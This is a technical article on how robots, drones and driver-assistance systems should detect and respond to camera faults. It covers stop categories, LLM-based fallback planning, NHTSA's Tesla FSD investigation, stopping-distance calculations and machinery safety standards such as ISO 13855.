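| 0 | The power goes off immediately | Off | The arm doesn't obey its controller |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine down, then the power goes off | Off | Someone has to clean the lens |
| 2 | The motors slow the machine down | On | The video has frozen for a moment |

In a category 0 stop, the motors can't help slow the arm, which leaves only the brakes and friction. The joints may stop at different times, which can take the gripper off its planned path. A category 1 stop can keep the gripper on that path, but it needs working motors and joint sensors. The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1.

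A category 2 stop is the most convenient for short camera faults because the motors keep their power and the robot can continue immediately. But a software error could set the arm moving again, so a separate safety function should monitor the joints and cut the power if they move.

A camera fault alone seldom justifies a category 0 stop, which immediately cuts power to the motors, because a problem like a dirty lens doesn't damage them. If the arm keeps moving after the monitor has commanded a gentler stop, cutting the power is the right next step.

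### When standing still is dangerous

Suppose an arm carries a load on a 50 cm cable at 0.5 m/s and stops abruptly. The load swings upwards until its kinetic energy has become potential energy, at a height of *v*²/(2*g*) = 0.5²/(2 × 9.81) m, or 1.3 cm. By then it has swung about 11 cm sideways past the gripper. A gradual stop reduces the swing. Cutting the power can be worse than stopping abruptly, because a magnetic or vacuum gripper may drop the load. The gripper should hold on without power, and the robot should lower the load before a long stop if it can do so without the camera.

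If a robot arm holds its position while its gripper is pressing on a person, it keeps pressing. For example, if the arm's controller acts like a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, and its target position is 3 cm below the surface of someone's hand, the gripper presses with 60 newtons for as long as the arm holds. Cutting the power may not help either, since the brakes can lock the arm with the hand still trapped. The arm should instead detect the contact from a force sensor or its motor currents, then yield or back off. People nearby also need a way to push the arm aside when its power is off.

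A camera fault could easily cause this situation. In the simulations by Suh and colleagues, a frozen wrist camera often made π0.5 press hard on objects. A late alarm might therefore make the arm hold when it should let go.

**A legged robot in mid-step.** A walking robot may be balanced only because its next foot is about to land. Locking the joints turns it into an upside-down pendulum. If its centre of mass is at height *h* and starts at a horizontal distance *x*₀ from the point of support, that distance grows approximately as

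*x* = *x*₀ cosh(*t* √(*g*/*h*))

If a walking robot freezes mid-step with its centre of mass 0.9 m high and 2 cm away from its balance point, that offset grows to about 27 cm within a second and the robot falls. The robot should instead complete the step and then stand or sit down. On flat ground, its balance controller can do this without the camera, using joint sensors, foot contacts and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. On stairs, the robot may also need a stored map of the steps.

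A vehicle that stops in a traffic lane can be hit from behind. *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking publication Land Line, describes an investigation of certain Freightliner trucks by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The regulator had received 18 complaints that the trucks' automatic emergency braking activated with no obstacle on the road. In some cases, the truck stopped completely in its lane.

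A vehicle with impaired cameras should usually slow down, switch on its hazard lights and leave the lane. To do so, it has to locate the edge of the lane and any vehicle beside it. If every camera fails at once, it can do this only with other sensors or with data recorded before the fault. Engineers therefore have to plan a fallback for each phase of a journey or task and check that the sensors it requires will still be available.

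### A fast check and a slow judgement

A flying drone can't safely switch itself off, but it may have several safe places to go. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that reacts quickly to anything unusual and then gives a slower language model time to choose a response.

An object detector first turns the camera image into text that lists the visible objects and where they are, such as on the ground or on the landing box. A small language model converts the text to an embedding *e*. AESOP compares it with the embeddings *e*<sub>i</sub> from earlier, uneventful flights:

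score = −max<sub>i</sub> (*e*<sub>i</sub> · *e*) / (‖*e*<sub>i</sub>‖ ‖*e*‖)

The fraction is the *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In one series of tests, Sinha and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from normal operation. About 5% of ordinary observations would exceed that threshold, so the second check has to dismiss many false alarms.

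For that second check, a larger language model receives the description of the scene and a list of possible responses. It then selects either continuing the flight or a specific fallback, such as landing in a field.

The drone keeps moving while the language model runs, so the planner has to keep the fallback areas within reach. At every step, it calculates one path to the normal destination and another to each available fallback area. These paths begin with the same command, so the drone's next movement never rules out all the fallbacks. The fallback paths also stay identical for *K* steps, the longest the model may take. After an alarm, the drone follows this shared section and can still reach any of those areas when the answer arrives.

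In the simulation, each step lasted 0.1 seconds, the model had up to 1.5 seconds to answer, and the paths covered 4 seconds. The fallback paths were therefore the same for the first 15 steps and could separate during the other 25. The drone slowed and descended during those first 15 steps.

Sinha and colleagues tested three planners in 500 simulated scenarios. With AESOP, the drone always reached the area the language model had chosen. A planner that prepared fallbacks but did not account for the model's delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that looked for a fallback only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%.

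The perfect result shows that the drone could carry out the model's decisions, but those decisions may be wrong. In a separate test on written descriptions of air-taxi flights, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning chose a fallback for 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. GPT-3.5 with the same kind of reasoning did so for 82% of the dangerous anomalies and 28% of the harmless ones.

The better model was also much slower. On the computer used for a real drone, the object detector and the small language model together took about 53 ms. Over the network, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds, which is over 12 times the limit in the simulation. Newer models may be faster, but the planner has to allow for the longest delay, not the average, because the guarantee no longer holds if an answer arrives late.

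AESOP is better suited to unfamiliar scenes than to camera faults. If the image is black, the object detector finds no objects, and the resulting empty description might resemble that of a clear landing site. A frozen image would still look familiar. AESOP's guarantee also assumes that the drone knows its own position and speed, which it may not if it estimates them from the faulty camera. When there is clear evidence of a camera fault, the robot should skip the language model and use a fallback it can carry out using its other sensors.

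Sentinel, a later system by some of the same researchers, also uses a slower vision-language model, but only to detect failures, not to plan a response. That may be enough for an arm that can safely hold its position while the model runs.

### Starting again

A robot that resumes at the first acceptable frame may repeatedly start and stop when glare comes and goes. This is dangerous because someone who sees the arm still may reach in just before it moves. Repeated stops can also make a suspended load swing further each time if their timing matches the load's natural swing period, which is about 1.4 seconds for the 50 cm cable.

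One way to prevent flicker is to use a lower threshold for resuming than for stopping. If the robot stops at a score of 0.8 and resumes only below 0.5, a score that varies between 0.75 and 0.85 stops it just once.

The robot can also wait for several good frames in a row before restarting. Suppose a dirty lens produces an acceptable-looking frame 20% of the time, independently of the frames before it. At 30 frames per second, a robot that needs one good frame restarts after 0.17 seconds on average. If it needs ten in a row, the average wait is over 100 hours. Good-looking frames often come in groups, so the real wait would be much shorter. A clean camera can supply ten good frames in a third of a second, so the check adds little delay.

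ActFovea's latched hold ends after enough fresh evidence, which may be sufficient where nobody can reach the robot. Where people can reach it, the hold should end only when someone who can see the whole work area deliberately resets it. After an emergency stop, IEC 60204-1 also requires a separate start command, so resetting the button doesn't restart the machine.

Before moving again after a stop, the robot should discard the rest of the old action chunk and plan from a new image, because someone may have moved the object or the arm may have sagged. The first movements should be slow. The controller should also count recent stops, so that a robot that stops repeatedly, for example three times in a minute, stays still and calls for help.

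### What a learned monitor can be credited with

Factory robots protect people through *safety functions*, such as limits on speed or force, and standards set how reliable these functions must be. A new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, came out in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 the complete installation.

The previous edition, from 2011, normally required *performance level d* and a *category 3* design. Performance level d means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Category 3 means that no single fault may disable the safety function, and that the system should detect such a fault where reasonably practicable. These design categories are unrelated to the stop categories. The 2025 edition states the requirements for individual safety functions more explicitly.

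To show with 95% confidence that a function has less than one dangerous failure per million hours, engineers would have to run one robot for about 3 million hours, or 340 years, without a dangerous failure. That is impractical, so they calculate the rate from data on the components, use duplicate channels and add automatic checks for faults. This works for relays and processors, but a learned monitor can miss a hazard even when all its hardware is working, so a component failure rate doesn't describe its main weakness.

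Cameras can still perform safety functions if engineers design them for that purpose. The IEC has technical specifications for *vision-based protective devices*. IEC TS 61496-4-2 covers devices that use a reference pattern, and IEC TS 61496-4-3 covers stereo cameras.

A device that monitors a pattern can stop the machine when part of the pattern disappears. The device doesn't have to recognise whether a person or dirt on the lens is blocking the pattern, because it responds the same way to both. The landmark in front of the agricultural camera worked on a similar principle. The device also has to check that its images are new, because a frozen image would still show the pattern.

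IEC 61496-1, the general part of the series, also sets requirements for internal faults. If a single fault stops the type of device covered by these specifications from detecting people, the device must enter a *lock-out*, which prevents the machine from operating normally until someone has dealt with the fault. A learned novelty score provides no comparable protection, because an encoder that doesn't respond to a hand produces a low score.

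Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on VLA-FAIL alone around people, which is consistent with the approach in the standards. They add that the other detectors they compared offer no formal guarantee either. An engineer can credit a learned monitor with preventing some failed tasks and damage, if tests support the claim, and with reducing how often the safety functions have to act.

Suppose a policy makes a dangerous movement once every 100 hours, and the monitor stops 90% of these movements in time. The robot's force limit then has to act once every 1,000 hours. It still has to work when that happens, so the monitor doesn't justify a higher force limit or a less reliable sensor. The monitor should be able to request a stop but never to cancel one that a safety function has triggered.

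### Handing over to a driver

A handover works only if the person notices the alert, understands it and has time to act. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) provides evidence about what can go wrong. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras to detect the road ahead. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary.

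When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when poor visibility impairs the cameras. NHTSA began investigating this *degradation detection system* in October 2024 and closed the first stage in March 2026. Its summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

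Tesla began developing an update to the system in June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. The update therefore seems at best a partial solution.

We can't tell from these crashes how often the system fails, because the summary leaves out the occasions when the system warned the driver in time. NHTSA says the crash count may also be too low because of limits in Tesla's data and labelling. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the regulator is examining whether six more crashes are connected.

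In July 2026, the regulator sent Tesla a detailed list of questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asks for the time between each of these pairs of events:

- An obstruction comes into view, and the system recognises it.
- The system recognises the obstruction, and it decides whether to stay engaged.
- The system first detects poor visibility, and it alerts the driver.
- The system alerts the driver, and it disengages.

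Engineers could record the same times for a robot. A single figure for the whole delay wouldn't show whether the detector was slow or the alert came too long after detection.

In its letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. A driver who is looking away from the screen could easily miss a silent warning. NHTSA says drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities or that they had to intervene.

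Reducing false alarms can make a system miss more real hazards. NHTSA asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause, and whether this affected the detection of real problems. On the day of the letter, the regulator closed a separate investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). This suggests that brief, unnecessary slowing may be acceptable in exchange for earlier warnings, although a complete stop on a motorway is more dangerous.

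The investigation is now in its second stage, an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October 2026, treats it as still open. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that moving to this stage means NHTSA has enough evidence to suspect a significant problem. It isn't a finding that the cars are defective. Outsiders can check little of the evidence. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's web page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

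A handover can also fail because the driver is asleep, which may have happened in the October crash. A Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in California and hit a parked police car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part. If the driver's account is correct, even an early visual alert might not have woken him.

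A car can use a driver-facing camera to check whether the driver is paying attention. Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD in November 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes, which say that this monitoring now works more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses, and that it is less strict in the settings for faster driving. Less strict monitoring could make handovers less reliable, but the notes include no measurements of its effect.

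Most robot arms can stop before they ask for help, so they don't need a person to react within seconds. But the person needs a view of the scene that doesn't come from the faulty camera, because a remote operator who receives the same frozen video as the policy can't see what is currently happening.

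## Detection time compared with robot speed

After a fault starts, a robot keeps moving until its brakes stop it, so even a correct alarm can come too late. The distance it covers depends on its speed, its brakes and every delay between the camera and the motors.

### From fault to standstill

Suppose a robot is moving at speed *v* when its camera fails. Let *T* be the total delay, from the start of the fault until the brakes begin to act. The robot keeps its speed during this time, so it covers a distance of *vT*. It then slows at a constant rate *a*, which takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2 and adds *v*²/(2*a*). The total is

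distance = *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*)

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 2 m/s², the distances are:

| Speed | During the delay | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.125 m | 0.016 m | 0.14 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.063 m | 0.31 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.5 m | 0.25 m | 0.75 m |
| 2 m/s | 1 m | 1 m | 2 m |

The lowest speed is the usual limit for an industrial arm while someone stands next to it and programs it by hand. The UR5e, a common collaborative arm, typically moves its gripper at about 1 m/s. Warehouse transport robots such as the MiR250 reach about 2 m/s.

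At low speeds, stopping distance depends much more on the delay than on the brakes. At 0.25 m/s, doubling the braking strength shortens the stop by 8 mm, while halving the delay shortens it by 6 cm. The robot travels as far during the delay as during braking when *v* = 2*aT*, which is 2 m/s in this example. Above that speed, most of the distance comes from braking.

The formula assumes that the robot doesn't speed up during the delay, but a camera fault can make it do so. In the tests by Shikada and colleagues, the arms sometimes jumped when the policy received no images. If an arm moving at 0.25 m/s accelerates at 1 m/s² throughout the half-second delay, it reaches 0.75 m/s and travels 0.39 m before stopping, instead of 0.14 m. For a safe estimate, *v* should therefore be the highest speed the controller allows, not the arm's current speed.

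An engineer can also turn the formula around to find the highest speed that fits into a clearance *d*:

*v* = √(*a*²*T*² + 2*ad*) − *aT*

With 0.2 m of clearance and the same delay and brakes, this gives √(1 + 0.8) − 1, or about 0.34 m/s.

### Where the delay comes from

The delay *T* is the sum of several smaller delays. The table compares a simple image check that runs on every frame with a score that the monitor can calculate only when the robot queries its policy. The figures are for a 30 Hz camera and a robot that carries out ten actions per query at 20 actions a second.

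| Source of delay | Image check on every frame | Score at each query |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next frame or query | up to 33 ms | up to 500 ms |
| Exposure and transfer of the image | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Calculating the score | 1 ms | 78 ms |
| Waiting for two more bad frames | 67 ms | none |
| Issuing the stop command | 49 ms | 49 ms |
| Brakes beginning to act | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Total | 220 ms | 697 ms |

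The 50 ms for the image is the delay that *Toward Real-Time VLAs* reported for a RealSense camera. The 78 ms is the time π0.5 takes per query with VLA-FAIL running. The 49 ms comes from the light-curtain system of Ram and colleagues, which used a small Raspberry Pi computer. They report that a faster processor could issue the command in 9 ms. The 20 ms for the brakes is an assumption, and engineers should measure the actual delay on their own robot.

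At 1 m/s, the robot with the image check stops after 0.47 m and the one with the query score after 0.95 m. Most of the difference comes from waiting for the next query. A faster graphics card would help little, since even an instant calculation would save only 78 ms.

### Delays hidden in chunks and averages

A monitor that runs only when the robot queries its policy cannot detect a fault while the arm carries out an action chunk, which takes 0.5 seconds here. If the fault begins at a random moment, the average wait until the next check is 0.25 seconds, but a safety calculation has to use the worst case of 0.5 seconds.

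Filters make the wait longer because they count queries instead of frames. A rule that requires three suspicious results in a row adds 67 ms at 30 frames a second, but one second at two queries a second.

Averages over time cause longer delays still. If the disagreement in VLA-FAIL's smoothed check on successive plans jumps from zero to a constant level, the score after *n* updates is

score = (1 − 0.9ⁿ) × new level

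After a jump in disagreement, the smoothed value takes 7 updates to reach half of the new level and 22 to reach 90%. Larger changes of plan therefore set off the alarm sooner, because they raise the disagreement further above the threshold. A jump to more than ten times the threshold sets off the alarm at the first update, while a jump to twice the threshold takes seven.

Seligmann and colleagues varied the amount of smoothing on the drawer task and found that more smoothing made the check more accurate but tended to delay its alarms. They chose an amount that balanced the two for detecting failed tasks, but that amount isn't necessarily right for stopping an arm before it hits something.

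Summing scores over a sliding window, as FIPER does, has a similar effect. Suppose the score is normally 1 per query, the window covers 25 queries and the alarm threshold is 34. If a fault raises the score to 3, the sum rises from 25 by 2 with each new query and passes the threshold at the fifth.

The next table shows the highest safe speed for several monitors, again with a deceleration of 2 m/s². The average in the last two rows comes from VLA-FAIL.

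| Monitor | Total delay | Speed limit with 0.2 m of clearance | Speed limit with 1 m of clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image check on every frame | 0.22 s | 0.56 m/s | 1.61 m/s |
| Score at each query | 0.70 s | 0.26 m/s | 1.04 m/s |
| Three suspicious queries in a row | 1.70 s | 0.12 m/s | 0.55 m/s |
| Average, threshold at 50% of the new level | 3.70 s | 0.05 m/s | 0.27 m/s |
| Average, threshold at 90% of the new level | 11.20 s | 0.02 m/s | 0.09 m/s |

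An arm at 0.05 m/s takes 10 seconds to move half a metre, which is too slow for most work. A smoothed score can still be used to detect that a task is going wrong, but it can't be relied on to keep the gripper from hitting a shelf 20 cm away.

The lower four limits also depend on the robot querying its policy every 0.5 seconds even when it moves slowly. It queries less often if the controller slows the arm by playing back the same actions at a lower rate. At 1 m/s, a chunk of ten actions covers 0.5 m. At half speed, the chunk takes one second and still covers 0.5 m, so the arm moves just as far between checks. To benefit from the lower speed, the robot also has to execute fewer actions per chunk or use a monitor that runs between policy queries.

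### Which checks should run on every frame

Checks for faults that can appear suddenly should run at the camera's full rate. These include the tests for old or repeated images, darkness, glare and lost detail, and the comparison of image motion with joint motion. None of them needs the policy's output. A 30 Hz camera delivers a frame every 33 ms, so a small learned detector can also keep up if it takes about 10 ms per image, as ReAP's does.

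The test for old images also needs its own timer. If a program checks the timestamp only when a frame arrives, it can't raise an alarm when the camera stops sending frames. A timer that raises an alarm 100 ms after the last frame arrived would detect this after about three missing frames.

A fast alarm is useful only if it can interrupt the motion. Some controllers load a whole chunk of actions and check for new instructions only when it finishes, so an alarm raised after 0.1 seconds might not take effect for another 0.4 seconds. The stop command should therefore go directly to the part of the controller that drives the motors, which can discard the remaining actions.

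Distances in the policy's own features and comparisons between plans can be computed only when the policy is next queried, so they suit faults that develop over several seconds, such as a policy that keeps reaching for an object in the wrong place. Slow vision-language models are better limited to questions that don't need an immediate answer, such as whether the task is making progress.

### Published detection times in seconds

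Papers on failure detection usually give the time of the first alarm as a fraction of the rollout. FIPER's average is 0.30. In a 20-second rollout, that means the alarm comes after 6 seconds, when an arm moving at 0.25 m/s has already travelled 1.5 m.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* reports the time of the first alarm as a fraction of the longest allowed rollout, which it measures in policy queries. It also gives the number of actions per query, so a reader can convert the fractions into actions. The last column assumes 20 actions a second. At 10, the times would double.

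| Task | First alarm, as a fraction | Queries | Actions | Time at 20 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.32 | 24 | 96 | 4.8 s |
| Stacking | 0.28 | 34 | 134 | 6.7 s |
| Pushing a T | 0.32 | 12 | 97 | 4.9 s |
| Rope (real) | 0.33 | 23 | 185 | 9.2 s |
| Chair (real) | 0.27 | 6 | 24 | 1.2 s |

The fractions are all close to 0.30, but the times differ by a factor of almost eight. The chair task has the earliest alarm mainly because its rollouts are short.

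These times are measured from the start of the rollout, not the start of the fault. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm 6 seconds into a 20-second rollout. The detection latency is 6 seconds if someone covered the lens at the start and 1 second if they covered it 5 seconds in, but both cases count as 0.30 (6/20). If they covered it 8 seconds in, the covered lens can't have caused the alarm, but the rollout still counts as an early detection if it ends in failure.

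In most of FIPER's tests, the unusual feature, such as a block of a different size, was there from the start. But the twisted rope's unusual bending became visible only after the robot had put one end down, so the true latency in that test was shorter than 9.2 seconds.

Missed failures also make detection times harder to compare. FIPER averages detection time only over the failures it detected, so missing a difficult failure can lower the average. The penalised detection time used for VLA-FAIL counts each missed failure as 1. A monitor that detects half of the failures immediately and misses the rest therefore averages 0.5, the same as one that detects every failure halfway through. Neither average can be used as the delay *T* in the stopping-distance formula.

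Seligmann and colleagues don't mark the moment when a rollout goes wrong because, they argue, doing so would take a lot of work and would be arbitrary when a policy can try again. That is reasonable for a dropped cup, which the robot may pick back up. A camera fault is different because the engineer can create it at a known moment.

The replay detector by Parameshwaran and colleagues has a median detection time of 1.23 seconds on a simulated arm, which is closer to the measurement required for the formula. At 0.25 m/s, the arm would travel 31 cm in that time, before receiving any stop command. ActFovea averages two small actions after detection, which take 0.1 seconds at 20 Hz. This figure excludes the time before detection.

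### Timing a real arm to standstill

None of the tests described so far measured the time from the start of a camera fault until a real robot stopped. The closest measurement comes from Ram and colleagues, who timed how long a Yaskawa GP4 factory arm took to stop after an object entered a light curtain. The table shows their median times.

| Event | Fixed curtain | Curtain that follows the robot |
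|---|---|---|
| Object enters | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| System detects it | 42 ms | 143 ms |
| System issues the stop command | 91 ms | 192 ms |
| Arm stands still | 374 ms | 475 ms |

With the fixed curtain, detection takes only 42 of the 374 ms. The largest part is the 283 ms between the stop command and the arm coming to rest, which Ram and colleagues attribute to the arm's software driver. If the arm had been moving at 1 m/s and slowed evenly during those 283 ms, it would have travelled 14 cm after the command.

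The curtain that follows the robot takes exactly 101 ms longer at every stage. The paper describes timed trials only for fixed curtains, so the researchers probably calculated the second column by replacing the detection time.

These times appear to leave out the wait for the four-frame filter. Including it raises the total from 374 ms to about 540 ms for the fixed curtain, and from 475 ms to about 1.05 seconds for the moving one, where the filter takes longer than all the other steps combined.

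The system also tests its own hardware once a second by scanning a white sheet fixed in front of the sensor. It switches the sensor off if the reflection is not as expected. The test is meant to protect people's eyes from a stuck laser, but a similar test could detect a blocked sensor. However, a test that runs once a second may take a full second to detect a fault, and a person can walk about 1.6 m in that time. The robots also have to stop when the sensor switches off, because it no longer protects anyone.

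Engineers can repeat this kind of measurement for a camera fault. At a recorded moment, a program between the camera and the policy can freeze the image, or a small motorised shutter can cover the lens. The engineers then need to log the times of the alarm, the stop command and the first moment when all joints are still.

The fault should begin at random moments within the chunk, because the delay can vary by half a second depending on when the next query is due. The engineer should judge the results by the slowest stop, not the median. If 59 trials at the robot's highest speed all end within 0.8 seconds, the engineer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such stops take no longer than that.

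### Distance from people: ISO 13855

The stopping-distance formula describes how far the robot moves, but the distance an approaching person covers before the machine stops also matters. The international standard for calculating that distance is ISO 13855, *Safety of machinery* (2024), now in its third edition. This edition came out on 21 November 2024 and goes back to a European standard from 1998, according to *From theory to safe implementation* (2025) by SICK, a safety-sensor maker that took part in the revision.

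The principle, in the words of Industrial Technology's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, is that dangerous movement must come to a standstill "before any part of the body can reach the danger point". The smallest permitted distance between the safeguard and the danger is

*S* = *K* × *T* + *D*<sub>DS</sub> + *Z*

Here *K* is the speed at which the person approaches, usually taken as 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a hand reaching in. *T* is the overall response time, which in this formula includes the time the machine takes to brake. *D*<sub>DS</sub> allows for how far someone can reach past the safeguard before it detects them, and *Z* covers further allowances, such as measurement tolerances.

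The older edition called the reaching distance *C*. According to Controls, Drives & Automation, the new one bases it on how far a person can reach over, through and under the protective field. Engineers should therefore recheck calculations from before 2024 instead of just renaming the variables.

With the fixed light curtain and its filter, *T* is about 0.54 seconds, so *K* × *T* is about 0.87 m for a person walking at 1.6 m/s. With the moving curtain, *K* × *T* is about 1.7 m. The moving curtain is meant to fit closely around the arm, but even in the 475 ms without the filter, a hand moving at 2 m/s covers 0.95 m. If the curtain is only a few centimetres from the arm, the hand can touch the arm while it is still moving. A tight curtain leaves more room for people to work, but it requires a much faster stop or a much slower arm.

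BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the British edition of the standard, doesn't cover people who approach by running, jumping or falling. At 3 m/s, a running person would move 1.6 m in the 0.54 seconds.

A monitor that only protects the policy from bad images doesn't change *T*, as long as another sensor detects people. If the same camera also detects people, the robot won't stop for a person who walks in just after the image freezes until the freeze check raises an alarm. *T* then has to allow for the longer of the two detection times, for a person or for a frozen image. If these are 0.1 and 0.3 seconds, the freeze check adds 1.6 m/s × 0.2 s, or 32 cm, to the required distance.

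### Speed-and-separation monitoring

A fixed distance wastes space when the robot is moving slowly or away from the person. In *speed-and-separation monitoring*, the robot continuously measures its distance from people and slows down or stops when they come too close. The method for robots comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification that ISO built into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 has a clause on the same idea, under the name speed and separation control. ISO also added a calculation for mobile machines when the direction of a person's approach is unknown, as is common in a warehouse.

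In simplified form, the distance has to cover the person's movement, the robot's movement and the uncertainty:

*S* = *v*<sub>h</sub> × (*T* + *v*/*a*) + *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*) + allowances

In this formula, *T* is only the delay before braking. The person walks at *v*<sub>h</sub> during both this delay and the braking time *v*/*a*. The next two terms add up to the robot's stopping distance, and the allowances cover the person's reach and errors in the measured positions.

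| Robot speed | Robot's stopping distance | Person's movement at 1.6 m/s | Distance needed, before allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.14 m | 1.0 m | 1.14 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.31 m | 1.2 m | 1.51 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.75 m | 1.6 m | 2.35 m |
| 2 m/s | 2 m | 2.4 m | 4.4 m |

These figures again assume a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 2 m/s². Slowing from 1 to 0.25 m/s cuts the distance by about half, but slowing further can't bring it below 0.8 m, because the person covers that much during the delay. Reducing the delay to 0.1 seconds brings the distance at 0.25 m/s down from 1.14 to 0.40 m. For a slow arm that works next to people, a faster sensor therefore shortens the distance more than a lower speed would.

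This calculation requires a reliable measurement of where people are, so it should use a certified safety sensor, such as a laser scanner, rather than the policy's camera. If that sensor fails, the robot has to stop because the distance to people is unknown.

### Slowing down before the image fails

Some faults develop gradually. Daylight fades over an hour, dust builds up over days, and a robot that drives into fog may pass through thinner fog first. The robot can slow down during this time so that it needs less distance to stop if the image becomes unusable.

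A mobile robot's speed limit can be based on how far ahead its camera still detects obstacles reliably. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 2 m/s², a robot that detects obstacles 2 m ahead can drive at up to 2 m/s. If darkness reduces this range to 1 m, solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives a limit of √(1 + 4) − 1, or 1.24 m/s. At 0.5 m, the limit is 0.73 m/s. These calculations include no safety margin, so the real limits should be lower.

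An arm has to stop within the clearance around it, which doesn't shrink as the image gets worse. An engineer can instead tie the arm's speed to an image score. Suppose the monitor stops the arm when the image's texture falls below 45% of the clean reference, as in the detector by Ma and colleagues. The arm could move at 1 m/s above 80% and slow linearly to 0.1 m/s at 45%. At 60%, it would move at about 0.49 m/s and stop within 0.30 m, compared with 0.75 m at 1 m/s.

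A false alarm does little harm here. If the image loses texture because the wrist camera is approaching a plain box, the arm only slows down just before it touches something, which many robots do anyway.

Slowing down can also keep the image usable for longer. If a camera doubles its exposure time because the room is getting darker, halving the speed keeps the motion blur the same. A slower arm also moves less between frames, so the position shown in each image is closer to the arm's actual position when the policy receives it.

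If a policy learned from demonstrations at normal speed, slow motion may differ from its training data, especially if its input includes joint speeds. Slowing the robot down as a precaution may then raise the novelty score, and the alarm would stop the robot. Engineers should include slow rollouts when they set the alarm threshold, and check that the policy still completes its tasks at those speeds.

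The robot has to start slowing well before the image becomes unusable, because the final change can be abrupt, as in the fog tests by Hefny and colleagues. Sudden faults, such as a frozen feed or a cloth falling over the lens, happen without warning, so the robot's normal working speed has to be low enough for it to stop in time after one.
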